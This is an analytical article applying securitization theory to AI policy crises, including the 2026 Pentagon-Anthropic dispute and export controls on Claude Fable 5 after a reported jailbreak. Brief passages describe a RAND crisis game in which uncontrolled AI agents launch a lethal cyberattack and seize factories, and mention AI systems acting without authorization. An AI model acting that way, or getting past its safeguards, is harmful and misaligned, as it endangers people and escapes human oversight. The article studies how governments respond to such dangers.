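# Securitization theory applied to crises involving AI

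## How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization is the process by which a political community comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. The concept comes from the academic field of international relations. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde built a theory around it in the late 1980s and the 1990s at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen, and other scholars named their approach the Copenhagen School. Researchers have since applied the theory mostly to migration, religion, the environment and health.

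Artificial intelligence is a newer case. A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm through misuse, accident or its own unauthorized action. A government could interpret such an incident in different ways. Officials might decide that the real danger is a hostile state with better AI, and press for faster development under defence and intelligence agencies. Or they might decide that the AI system itself is the danger and restrict work on it, as governments have done with some pathogens. Securitization theory can help trace what happens between the incident and the response.

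### Security as a speech act

Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) responded to a debate that ran through the 1980s over what counts as security. Traditional scholars meant the military defence of the state, while reformers wanted to include welfare, migration and environmental damage. Wæver thought the reformers were wrong to keep assuming that security exists in the world before anyone speaks of it and that more of it is always better. Their broader definition also had no natural limit. Wæver objected that when Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg tied security to survival, development, freedom and identity, they made everything a potential security problem.

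Ole Wæver proposed studying what happens when a person in authority calls something a security problem. He drew on the philosopher John L. Austin, who had noticed that some utterances, known as speech acts, do things as well as describe them. A person who says "I bet you five pounds", for example, has placed a bet. Similarly, a minister who declares a wave of strikes a threat to national security claims a special right for the state to use whatever means will stop them. The claim can change what the government is able to do even if the strikes pose no such threat.

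The word "security" gets its force from its history in war. A state at war may cease to exist as a sovereign state, and if it does, none of its other questions matter. Everything else therefore has to wait, and each side has reason to use all its forces. Wæver took this reasoning from the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz and argued that people can apply it to economic, political or environmental matters where no army is involved. They then treat these matters as urgent, put them ahead of other business and claim the right to use extraordinary means.

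Wæver argued that if declaring an issue a security problem makes it one, then the people in a position to do so, mostly state elites, can use such declarations to take control of the issue. He saw little point in accusing elites of violating the people's true security, since every attempt to define the people's objective interests had failed. He thought it more useful to ask whether an issue should be treated as a security matter at all.

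Desecuritization is the return of an issue from security handling to ordinary politics. It differs from making people safer. In Wæver's terms, a country with a security problem has security if it has a defence and insecurity if it doesn't, but in both cases it still thinks about the matter as one of threat and defence. After desecuritization, it no longer does. His main example was Cold War Europe, where the communist governments of the East treated almost any contact between their societies and the West as potentially destabilizing. West German politicians of the détente period, including Willy Brandt, tried to remove some of the threats those governments could point to, and with them some of the excuses for repression. Egbert Jahn described the task as turning threats into challenges.

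The end of that story also gave Wæver a case of failure, and it shows that a claim of danger can fail even when the speaker commands an army and a police force. Eastern European regimes had survived earlier crises by replacing a leader and having the new one call for order. In 1989 nobody in the inner circle wanted to make that call. Wæver acknowledged that economic decline had weakened these governments for years, but he thought it could not by itself explain so sudden a collapse. He attributed the change to the elites' loss of belief in their own account of the world.

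### From ordinary politics to exceptional measures

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, developed the idea into a framework that other researchers could apply. They arranged public issues along a range. At one end are non-politicized issues, which the state leaves alone and nobody debates. In the middle are politicized issues, which are part of ordinary policy. Ministers make decisions about them, legislatures fund them, and opponents object and sometimes win. At the other end are securitized issues, which are taken out of ordinary politics because enough of the relevant people accept that survival is at stake and that the usual rules can be set aside. An issue's place on the range does not depend on how much harm it does, so a politicized issue may kill more people than a securitized one.

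The process starts with a securitizing actor, the person or body that claims there is a threat. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* follows the 1998 book in including political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists and pressure groups among the possible actors. Scientists and companies can also try to securitize an issue, though they will not all be taken equally seriously.

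An actor makes a securitizing move by claiming that something threatens survival and needs exceptional measures. A finance minister makes one by saying that the state will collapse by Friday unless parliament grants emergency powers tonight, but not by warning that a bank failure would be expensive. Only the first statement has the three marks that Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, takes from Wæver's later work: survival, priority of action and urgency.

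Every claim that something is a security threat has a referent object, which is whatever the speaker presents as threatened and deserving protection. In the classic cases it is the state or the nation, but it can also be a way of life, a faith, or humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver call securitization on a scale above the state macrosecuritization. The referent object and the threat can vary separately. Two officials may both speak for the survival of the nation while one points to a foreign army and the other to a virus, and they will ask for very different measures.

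The securitizing move then needs acceptance from an audience, such as a public, a legislature or other officials. If the audience refuses, E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* describes the case as failed securitization. Many people who use the word loosely overlook this step. A senator who calls something an existential threat has attempted securitization, but we can't tell from the speech alone whether the attempt worked.

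Acceptance makes exceptional measures possible, meaning actions outside normal procedure, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of rules. According to Stritzel, Wæver sees the main effect of speaking security as the possibility that an audience will tolerate the breaking of rules it would otherwise have insisted on. The 1998 book requires an argument to resonate enough to make emergency measures legitimate, even if the government has not yet used them. That threshold is sensible, because a government may gain the freedom to act without using it immediately, but it makes cases harder to judge because there is little evidence of tolerance that has not been tested.

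### Why an event does not settle what the threat is

In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were at war with a virus and justified his measures by the security of citizens and the cohesion of the nation. Boris Johnson used similar language in Britain that week. Baele and Thomson note that the Swedish authorities, facing the same virus, resisted such language and preferred softer norms based on individual responsibility. The comparison is loose, since the countries also differ in law and administrative habit, but it shows that the virus did not dictate the French response. That response also depended on someone saying what kind of problem the virus was and on others accepting that description.

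In Wertman and Kaunert's (2023) strong statement of the constructivist position, an issue becomes a security threat because an audience accepts the securitizing actor's position, whatever the objective danger. This claim concerns the issue's political status and does not imply that the danger is imaginary. A virus kills people whether or not a president declares war on it, and Wæver, when he argued against treating environmental damage as a security matter, granted that the damage could be just as serious as a military threat. Securitization theory does not assess how dangerous something is, which is a question for experts such as epidemiologists or engineers.

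Events do matter to the outcome, because they make some claims easier to believe than others. The Copenhagen School deals with this through what it calls facilitating conditions, an adaptation of Austin's point that a speech act works only in the right circumstances. (A stranger who wanders into a church and pronounces two people married has married nobody.) Stritzel quotes three conditions from the 1998 book:

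- The speaker has to follow the grammar of security, which means presenting a threat to survival that calls for urgent and exceptional action.
- The speaker needs a position of authority towards the audience, since people weigh a warning partly by who gives it.
- The alleged threat has features that help or hinder the claim.

An incident most directly affects the last of these. Few events need less interpretation than a foreign army crossing the border, because generations of people have learned what it means. Wæver noted that even then, a state needs the means to resist as well as the words to declare a threat.

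Accidents are harder to frame as security issues because they have no enemy. Wæver pointed out that environmental threats are generally unintentional, whereas the field of security developed around contests between wills, in which one side tries to impose itself on another. Speakers who want an accident treated as a security issue would probably look for a hostile will behind it, or for an enemy who could benefit from it. AI incidents are unusual because some involve a human attacker, some involve only carelessness, and in others the system's own unauthorized actions can look very much like intentional acts.

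### Who the audience is, and whether it must agree

The 1998 book makes securitization depend on acceptance by an audience but says little about that audience. Wæver later conceded that the term "audience" needed a better definition. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka 2016), a review of the field, treats the audience as one of the least developed parts of the original theory. The gap is serious because two researchers can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether securitization took place.

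Stritzel criticizes the theory's logic, noting that a single page of the 1998 book describes securitization both as an utterance that is itself the act and as a process in which people build a shared understanding of a threat. On the first reading, the audience is hardly needed. Stritzel prefers the second, in which the speech is only one part of a longer process and the audience's history, the speaker's standing and the ideas already in circulation all matter. He also asks what role the audience has when the speaker is a dictator, and which audience counts when there are several.

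Thierry Balzacq had made a related complaint in 2005, arguing that the Copenhagen School reduced security to a fixed procedure, like a wedding or a bet, that succeeds once its conditions are met. Persuading a country that it is in danger is messier than that. Balzacq wanted researchers to study the audience as an active party in a particular setting. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, cites his argument and notes that the procedural account leaves out rival coalitions that answer a securitizing move with their own appeals, as well as public intellectuals and media who question it.

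Vuori defends the speech-act reading, arguing that a researcher can take context seriously without giving up speech act theory or turning the study into a map of social causes. The researcher examines how security speech changes the social and political situation, and the people who speak security remain responsible for what they have done. Vuori's work on China also addresses part of the worry about dictators. Authoritarian leaders still need legitimacy, so they too must convince somebody, though perhaps a party elite rather than the public.

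A more practical answer is to distinguish between several audiences. Mark Salter identifies popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, in which audiences have different expectations of a convincing claim. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka add that researchers should look for the enabling audience, the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act. They cite Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair did not win the public's moral support, but Parliament formally agreed and the invasion went ahead.

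Blair's attempt failed if the test is public agreement, but it succeeded if the test is the consent he needed to act. Roe's distinction lets a researcher record both facts, which seems better than forcing a single verdict. It also draws attention to small audiences. A committee with access to classified briefings, or a handful of senior officials, may be the only body whose agreement a government needs. In that case, researchers can learn little from opinion polls about whether securitization has happened.

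### Dramatic speech or bureaucratic routine

Some researchers doubt that securitization should be studied through speeches. Didier Bigo and the scholars grouped with him as the Paris School study what police officers, border guards, intelligence officers and other security professionals do at work. Croft calls the theory of Bigo and Jef Huysmans "insecuritization" and counts both it and the Copenhagen approach among the main European contributions to the subject.

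The argument draws heavily on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Security professionals form what he called a field, a social space whose members compete for standing and share habits of work and a view of what counts as knowledge. Much of their influence comes from their claim to know more about danger than outsiders do. Over time they apply their existing methods to new problems. Bigo's example is how European agencies came to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one continuous problem. Because the same officers dealt with asylum seekers and terrorists, the two became linked without any minister having to announce a resemblance, and other ways of looking at the matter, such as social inequality, dropped out of view.

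Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka collect further evidence of this kind. Balzacq's own research on the European Union found that linked databases widened the reach of security work and changed how some of the officials who used them understood their jobs. Tugba Basaran studied airport waiting zones where states hold travellers, and found that governments had used ordinary law to create an apparently exceptional space. If she is right, researchers who look only for emergency decrees will miss much of what matters.

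Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde did allow for routine in *Security*. They argued that when a threat persists, the sense of urgency becomes built into institutions. Defence ministries do not have to prove each year that invasion would be bad, because an earlier claim about survival still justifies the budget. A second reply to the Paris approach is that if any routine of a security agency counts as securitization, the concept loses the contrast with normal politics that made it useful. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka accept at least part of this loss and conclude that emergency measures do not always characterize security situations and that the boundary between security and politics is not fixed.

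Studying a crisis probably requires both approaches. A speech can explain why rules changed in a given week, but it explains less well why a particular agency got the job, which likely depends a great deal on the tools, staff and contacts the agency had before the crisis. The routine approach also gives researchers a reason to keep looking after the speeches stop, since a reporting channel or shared database set up in an emergency can outlast the sense of danger.

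### Threat and risk

Governments also deal with dangers by setting standards, requiring inspections and planning for bad years, without claiming that the nation faces imminent destruction. Olaf Corry argued in a 2012 article on climate politics that this is a separate logic, which he called "riskification". In this distinction, a threat is a direct cause of harm that a state can block or defeat, while a risk is a set of conditions that make harm possible. Treating a danger as a risk leads to lasting programmes that reduce vulnerability and improve how people govern the thing they value.

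A city may fear that its dam will fail and cause a flood. If it fears a saboteur, it posts guards and may close the road. If it worries about the dam's age, it pays for inspections, lowers the reservoir and changes the building rules downstream. In the second case, the city has no enemy and no need to suspend normal procedures. Corry thought much of what scholars had described as the securitization of climate change looked more like this second case.

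Risk-based governance here means handling possible future harm through precaution and regulation, without claiming an immediate threat to survival. The category helps avoid the common error of counting every safety rule as a step towards emergency rule. A law that requires AI companies to test their systems and report accidents is part of normal politics, even if a legislator uses the word "security" in the debate.

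Critics can reply that Corry's distinction is hard to apply in practice. Baele and Thomson mention such a dispute over European migration policy, in which Andrew Neal found securitization too narrow an idea and preferred to speak of risk management, while other scholars saw plain securitization. Members of the Paris School would add that security professionals extend their reach through risk-assessment tools such as profiling and databases. The objection has some force, because mild language does not guarantee mild measures. The distinction still holds if one checks what officials did as well as how they spoke, since a precautionary rule that can be challenged in court and in the legislature differs in substance from a power that can be challenged in neither.

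### Five questions for judging a case

Baele and Thomson complain that empirical studies of securitization seldom explain their choice of speeches, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka observe that the literature focuses heavily on successful cases. Using a fixed set of questions helps with both problems because researchers then have to look for refusals and missing steps.

1. Who claimed a threat to survival? The answer should name a person or body and a statement. General alarm in the press is weaker evidence than a claim from someone with authority over the matter. If nobody made such a claim, the case may be one of risk-based governance, or one of the quiet extensions of security work that Bigo describes.

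2. To what? This question identifies the referent object, and it needs a companion: what did the speaker present as the source of the danger? A speaker who names the nation as the thing to protect has not yet told us whether the danger is a rival state or a machine.

3. Who accepted it? Roe's distinction applies here. Formal agreement shows up in votes, orders and signatures, while moral support shows up in opinion surveys or in the absence of resistance. Refusals belong in the record too, as do audiences whom nobody asked.

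4. Which normal rules were set aside? Secrecy, emergency powers and suspended procedures count. A new rule passed in the usual way does not, though Basaran's airports are a warning that ordinary law can produce exceptional treatment. Where no rule gave way, the researcher needs other evidence that the audience would have tolerated it.

5. Who gained control? Wæver expected power holders to use security claims to take charge of an issue, and the beneficiary need not be the person who raised the alarm. When Donald Trump declared the United States at war with an invisible enemy in 2020, he went on to place the production of medical supplies under the coordination of two cabinet secretaries, one for health and one for homeland security. The military rhetoric alone would not have told an observer that the health department would share the lead.

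## How far AI was already a security matter before July 2026

The governments that faced the AI incidents of summer 2026 already had settled ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Such talk does not by itself show that a government acted, but in the United States officials had also begun to act on it. Between February and June 2026, the Trump administration labelled an American AI company a risk to national security and used export law in a way that took two of the world's most capable AI models out of use.

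### Threat and risk in American speech

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 25 speech acts about AI from American government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They marked passages with 30 codes, short labels such as "risk" or "adversary". Most codes came from securitization theory, and they added others after a first reading. They counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together.

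"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 appearances, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Control" had 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. The pairings tell us more than the totals:

| | Risk | Threat | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |

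Across all the texts, "risk" was about three times as common as "threat". It was more than nine times as common alongside "regulation", but less than twice as common alongside "security". "Adversary" and "regulation" appeared together once. People who wrote about rules for AI evidently used a different vocabulary from people who wrote about enemies.

Government documents split in the same way. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Two of the 25 speech acts, including a 2024 State Department text, had no security language of either kind and treated AI as an ordinary policy matter.

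Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate explains much of the difference, since a national security commission will tend to look for threats to national security. Most of the threat-centred documents dated from Trump's first term and most of the risk-centred ones from Biden's, but they had too few texts to tell whether the president's party also mattered.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the language of Biden's order "risk-based securitization". The order named national security as something AI could damage, but it mainly required developers of large models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves point out that aviation and pharmaceutical companies have similar duties. Such a requirement is risk-based governance under Corry's distinction between threat and risk.

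Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024 that treated humanity as a whole as the referent object and called for international governance. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count this as a full threat-based attempt at macrosecuritization. That seems generous, because the statement contains a claim about survival and a call for priority but no exceptional measure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, wrote in 2024 about a narrower referent object, a "free world" that China might overtake.

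The study covers only twenty-five texts, so a single long report can supply a large share of the counts. The two researchers chose the texts themselves and report no test of whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. Both work for an organization concerned with global catastrophic risks, which funded the study. The contrast between Biden's order and the commission's report is large enough to hold despite these limitations, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The study also does not show how any audience responded.

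### The same words in three jurisdictions

Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argued that China's central government treated AI as a security matter in order to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public behind its AI plans. The government could draw on a long-standing anxiety about falling behind in technology and on the party's concern for its own hold on power. In this account, security language speeds up AI development by getting many people to work on it as a national project.

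Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared more recent official texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. They built a network of terms for each jurisdiction by sliding a window of 15 words along the texts and linking terms that fell inside it together. To remove links that arise only because both terms are common, they scored each pair by normalized pointwise mutual information:

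NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means that the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means that they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also measured how many links each term had and how influential it was, with influence giving more weight to links with well-connected terms.

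| | Most connected term | Most influential term | Term closest to "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | high risk (0.367) | conformity assessment (0.455) | health (0.517) |
| United States | risk (0.388) | education (0.437) | robustness (0.383) |
| China | *anquan* (0.286) | generated content (0.484) | stability (0.242) |

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that European, American and Chinese officials use the same words for different things. European officials treat AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, American officials as a system whose performance each sector should manage, and Chinese officials as a service that must not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang therefore expect international agreements on "AI safety" to fail in practice, even where the parties sincerely want them.

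The evidence for the American result on safety is much weaker than for the European one. In the figures Guo and Zhang publish, "robustness" occurs in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". Because each window is 15 words long and starts one word after the last, a single use of a word is counted in 15 windows. The link between safety and robustness therefore appears to depend on one sentence. In the European texts, "safety" and "health" occur together in 715 windows. The American texts also include Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

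Guo and Zhang assume that all three powers have securitized AI. Their own findings suggest otherwise for Europe, where the central terms describe paperwork, and for the United States, where they describe schools, jobs and banks. Guo and Zhang also claim that the difference in vocabulary shows states are not competing over a single asset, but governments can regulate AI in incompatible ways and still want the same chips and models.

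### National security as a reason not to regulate

In American politics, security arguments about AI have often served people who wanted fewer rules. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and cited competition with China as a reason. In this rival-as-threat framing, the danger is that a hostile state gets ahead in AI.

Gilad Abiri's essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the bargain behind such arguments the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments give up safety oversight because they believe dominance in AI will protect them, and each side's fear of the other gives both a reason to drop safeguards. Abiri argues that the bargain fails even as a security policy, because leads in AI last only months and unregulated systems also endanger the country that deregulated.

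These arguments fit securitization theory awkwardly because the speaker claims there is a threat but asks the state to hold back. A legislature breaks no rule by declining to pass a bill, so its decision doesn't count as an exceptional measure, even if fear of China explains the vote.

The Trump administration held to this position on exports too. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule extending export controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Thirteen months later, the department imposed a much broader restriction on a single company.

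### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

That company was Anthropic, a San Francisco firm that makes the Claude models. Its conflict with the government began over a contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

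In late February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued directives against Anthropic, and Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, observed that neither man cited any legal authority. The government gave its legal basis in March in two letters, each relying on a different procurement statute, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic sued over one designation in California and over the other in Washington. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic that the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company.

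The practical effect was narrower than the language suggested. MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts but could use them elsewhere. A California judge blocked a broader plan to end the rest of the government's dealings with the company. On April 8 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the Pentagon's need to secure AI technology during an active military conflict.

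In August the California court held that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, but on September 25 the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a supplier that was able to build limits into a model the military relied on.

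A decision to stop buying Claude would have been ordinary procurement. The Pentagon went further by applying a label associated with foreign adversaries to a domestic firm with which it was negotiating, and Trump and Hegseth announced the decision before anyone had given a legal ground. The designation is best described as a procurement measure that officials defended with exceptional language. Courts remained open and sometimes ruled against the government, which counts against calling it a suspension of normal rules. The threat officials described was also unusual. They feared that an American company might keep control of its own product, while a rival state's progress and AI acting on its own featured little.

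### Two directives in June 2026

The administration's general policy on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, was milder. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (full text in White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He had nearly signed a similar draft in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting top AI executives (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

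The order gives agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to some of them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, uses the process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Under the arrangement, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

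This is an ordinary and weak form of regulation. Trump specified that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence or clearance before release, and he opened the order by praising the removal of bureaucratic constraints. The order has a security character because the NSA runs the testing. Developers can volunteer a model, which the agency then judges by a test that outsiders cannot inspect. Such secrecy is routine for the NSA but new for commercial software, and the order gave the agency a place in AI policy before the summer's incidents.

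Three days later Trump issued a memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it he explicitly framed rivals as a threat. He accused America's competitors of deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight, and promised a decisive and enduring advantage over every adversary. He told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to revise their purchasing within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers.

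The memorandum also turned the lesson officials drew from the Anthropic dispute into a general rule, though it does not name the company. Agencies must ensure, through contract terms or otherwise, that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that the memorandum paid only lip service to civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy group, reads such documents sceptically, but its complaint is hard to assess from outside because Trump also ordered a classified annex.

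Most of this is procurement. Presidents regularly tell the armed forces what to buy and on what terms, and classified annexes are common in defence policy. The memorandum shows that the national security agencies already had instructions to adopt AI faster, which an incident might later strengthen or interrupt.

### Export controls and the suspension of Fable 5

The government intervened again just after Anthropic released two new models. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a restricted group of users. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

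The controls do explain the suspension of Fable 5, although Lutnick had not ordered a complete shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. Officials may have foreseen or even wanted that result. According to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

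Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not state the danger or give a basis for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg News, which saw a copy (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company said a demonstration of the jailbreak had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told Congress that the letter followed the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

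The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The department fairly often uses such private notices, called "is-informed" letters, for example to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

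Lutnick's use of them was new in several ways. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also concluded in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access. The ban covered all foreigners, although it was based on a regulation concerning the intelligence services of certain countries.

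The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on June 30 he withdrew the June 12 controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the withdrawal. Anthropic in turn promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Companies were now under some pressure to follow the voluntary arrangement of June 2. When Kessler was asked in Congress what would happen if the next company declined to volunteer, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

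Of all the American actions before July 2026, the June 12 letter comes closest to an exceptional measure, although Lutnick invoked existing statutes, a customer of Anthropic was able to sue, and the ban ended quickly. Lutnick bypassed the department's published position on remote access, gave no reasons, and acted without the review by other departments that a licence application receives, though Kessler said that such letters do not require it. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order built on voluntary cooperation, declining to create for the industry the kind of requirement that Lutnick then privately imposed on one company. The letter did not violate the order, whose disclaimer about licences applied only to its own section on frontier models and left other laws untouched.

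It is harder to say whether this was securitization. No official had first told the public or Congress that the nation's survival was at stake and asked for permission to act. Only the agreement of a few officials mattered, and legislators learned of the letter afterwards. Members of both parties then questioned how the bureau worked. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained of policy made through private letters to individual companies. The use of such letters resembles the quiet extension of existing tools that Bigo and the Paris School describe.

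Using export law also affected what the threat appeared to be. The reported concern was a limited AI-as-threat framing, since the danger lay in what the model could do once someone bypassed its safeguards. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, but export law concerns foreigners, so a concern about the model's abilities became a ban based on nationality.

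## How one AI incident can be presented as several different threats

After a serious AI incident, officials would have to decide whether the danger came from the AI system or from a foreign rival, perhaps before anyone knew what had happened. Much of the incident's effect on AI development would depend on that decision. A government that fears a rival has reason to build AI faster, but one that fears the technology itself may want to stop development, or to take control of it and continue.

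### Two questions to ask of any claim

After an AI incident, people's claims can differ in what they present as the threat (a rival state or AI itself) and in what they want to protect (the nation or humanity). The review *'Securitization' revisited* calls the source of the threat the referent subject, to distinguish it from the referent object, which is the thing to be protected.

*The securitisation of climate change*, a comparison of Germany, Mexico, Turkey and the United States, uses a similar grid. It sorts claims by whether the speaker wants to protect a territory, individuals or the planet, and by whether the speaker describes a threat or a risk. For AI, it also matters who owns the dangerous technology, because a government can fear AI and still want more of it than its rivals have.

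| The threat | What needs protection | Measures the claim supports | Likely effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state | The nation | Retaliation, export controls, emergency defence contracts, suspended safety rules for domestic companies | Faster at home, perhaps slower in the rival state |
| A rival state | Humanity | Joint development among allies, shared computing power, exclusion of the rival from research | Faster within the alliance |
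| AI itself | The nation | Emergency shutdowns, state custody of the most capable models, classified research | Slower in public, but possibly as fast or faster in secret |
| AI itself | Humanity | An international halt, limits on capability, inspection of data centres | Slower everywhere if the leading states agree, otherwise little change |

The effects on pace are inferences from the measures. Real speakers often mix the combinations, and some measures fit more than one combination. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a government that makes its AI companies guard their model weights so that China cannot copy them. The officials are thinking only of a rival, but the same precautions also keep the models away from terrorists. Similarly, a government that limits what AI models can do in biology to protect its own citizens also protects people in other countries.

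Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on the referent object than on how officials describe the threat and which measures they choose. That seems right for safeguards like these, but less so for who should possess the most capable systems. Officials have a reason to keep such a system for themselves if they want to protect the nation, but to prevent anyone from building it if they want to protect humanity.

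### Why fear of AI need not stop work on it

AI-as-threat framing, the claim that the danger is AI itself, whoever owns it, might lead to a halt in AI development. RAND, an American research organization, has sketched eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In one of them, "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale AI malfunction.

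A government that mainly wants to protect its own nation could respond differently. Suppose its officials conclude that an AI system could disable the country's hospitals or power grid. They take the system off the market so that criminals and foreign agents can't use it, and to the public this looks like a shutdown. But the officials also want to understand the system, and they expect other countries to build something similar. So they keep a copy in a classified laboratory and give security clearances to the engineers who made it, who continue the work in secret.

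A RAND exercise provides some evidence that officials might think this way. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a crisis game held in 2025. Players acting as senior members of the National Security Council advised the president on a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were taking over factories. In every run, at least some players still argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against such attacks, and they wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development while the attacks went on.

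The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that speculative warnings about existential risk, together with talk of an arms race, are already being used to justify deploying military AI faster and under weaker safety standards than those for nuclear systems. This is a critic's account, and it is hard to prove how people use a warning. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that someone can believe AI is extremely dangerous and want the armed forces to have it first for that very reason.

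State custody could also slow the work down. Fewer researchers would have clearance, and the company would lose its income from customers. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the work had slowed, because the government would not have to publish its progress.

### Outcomes without securitization

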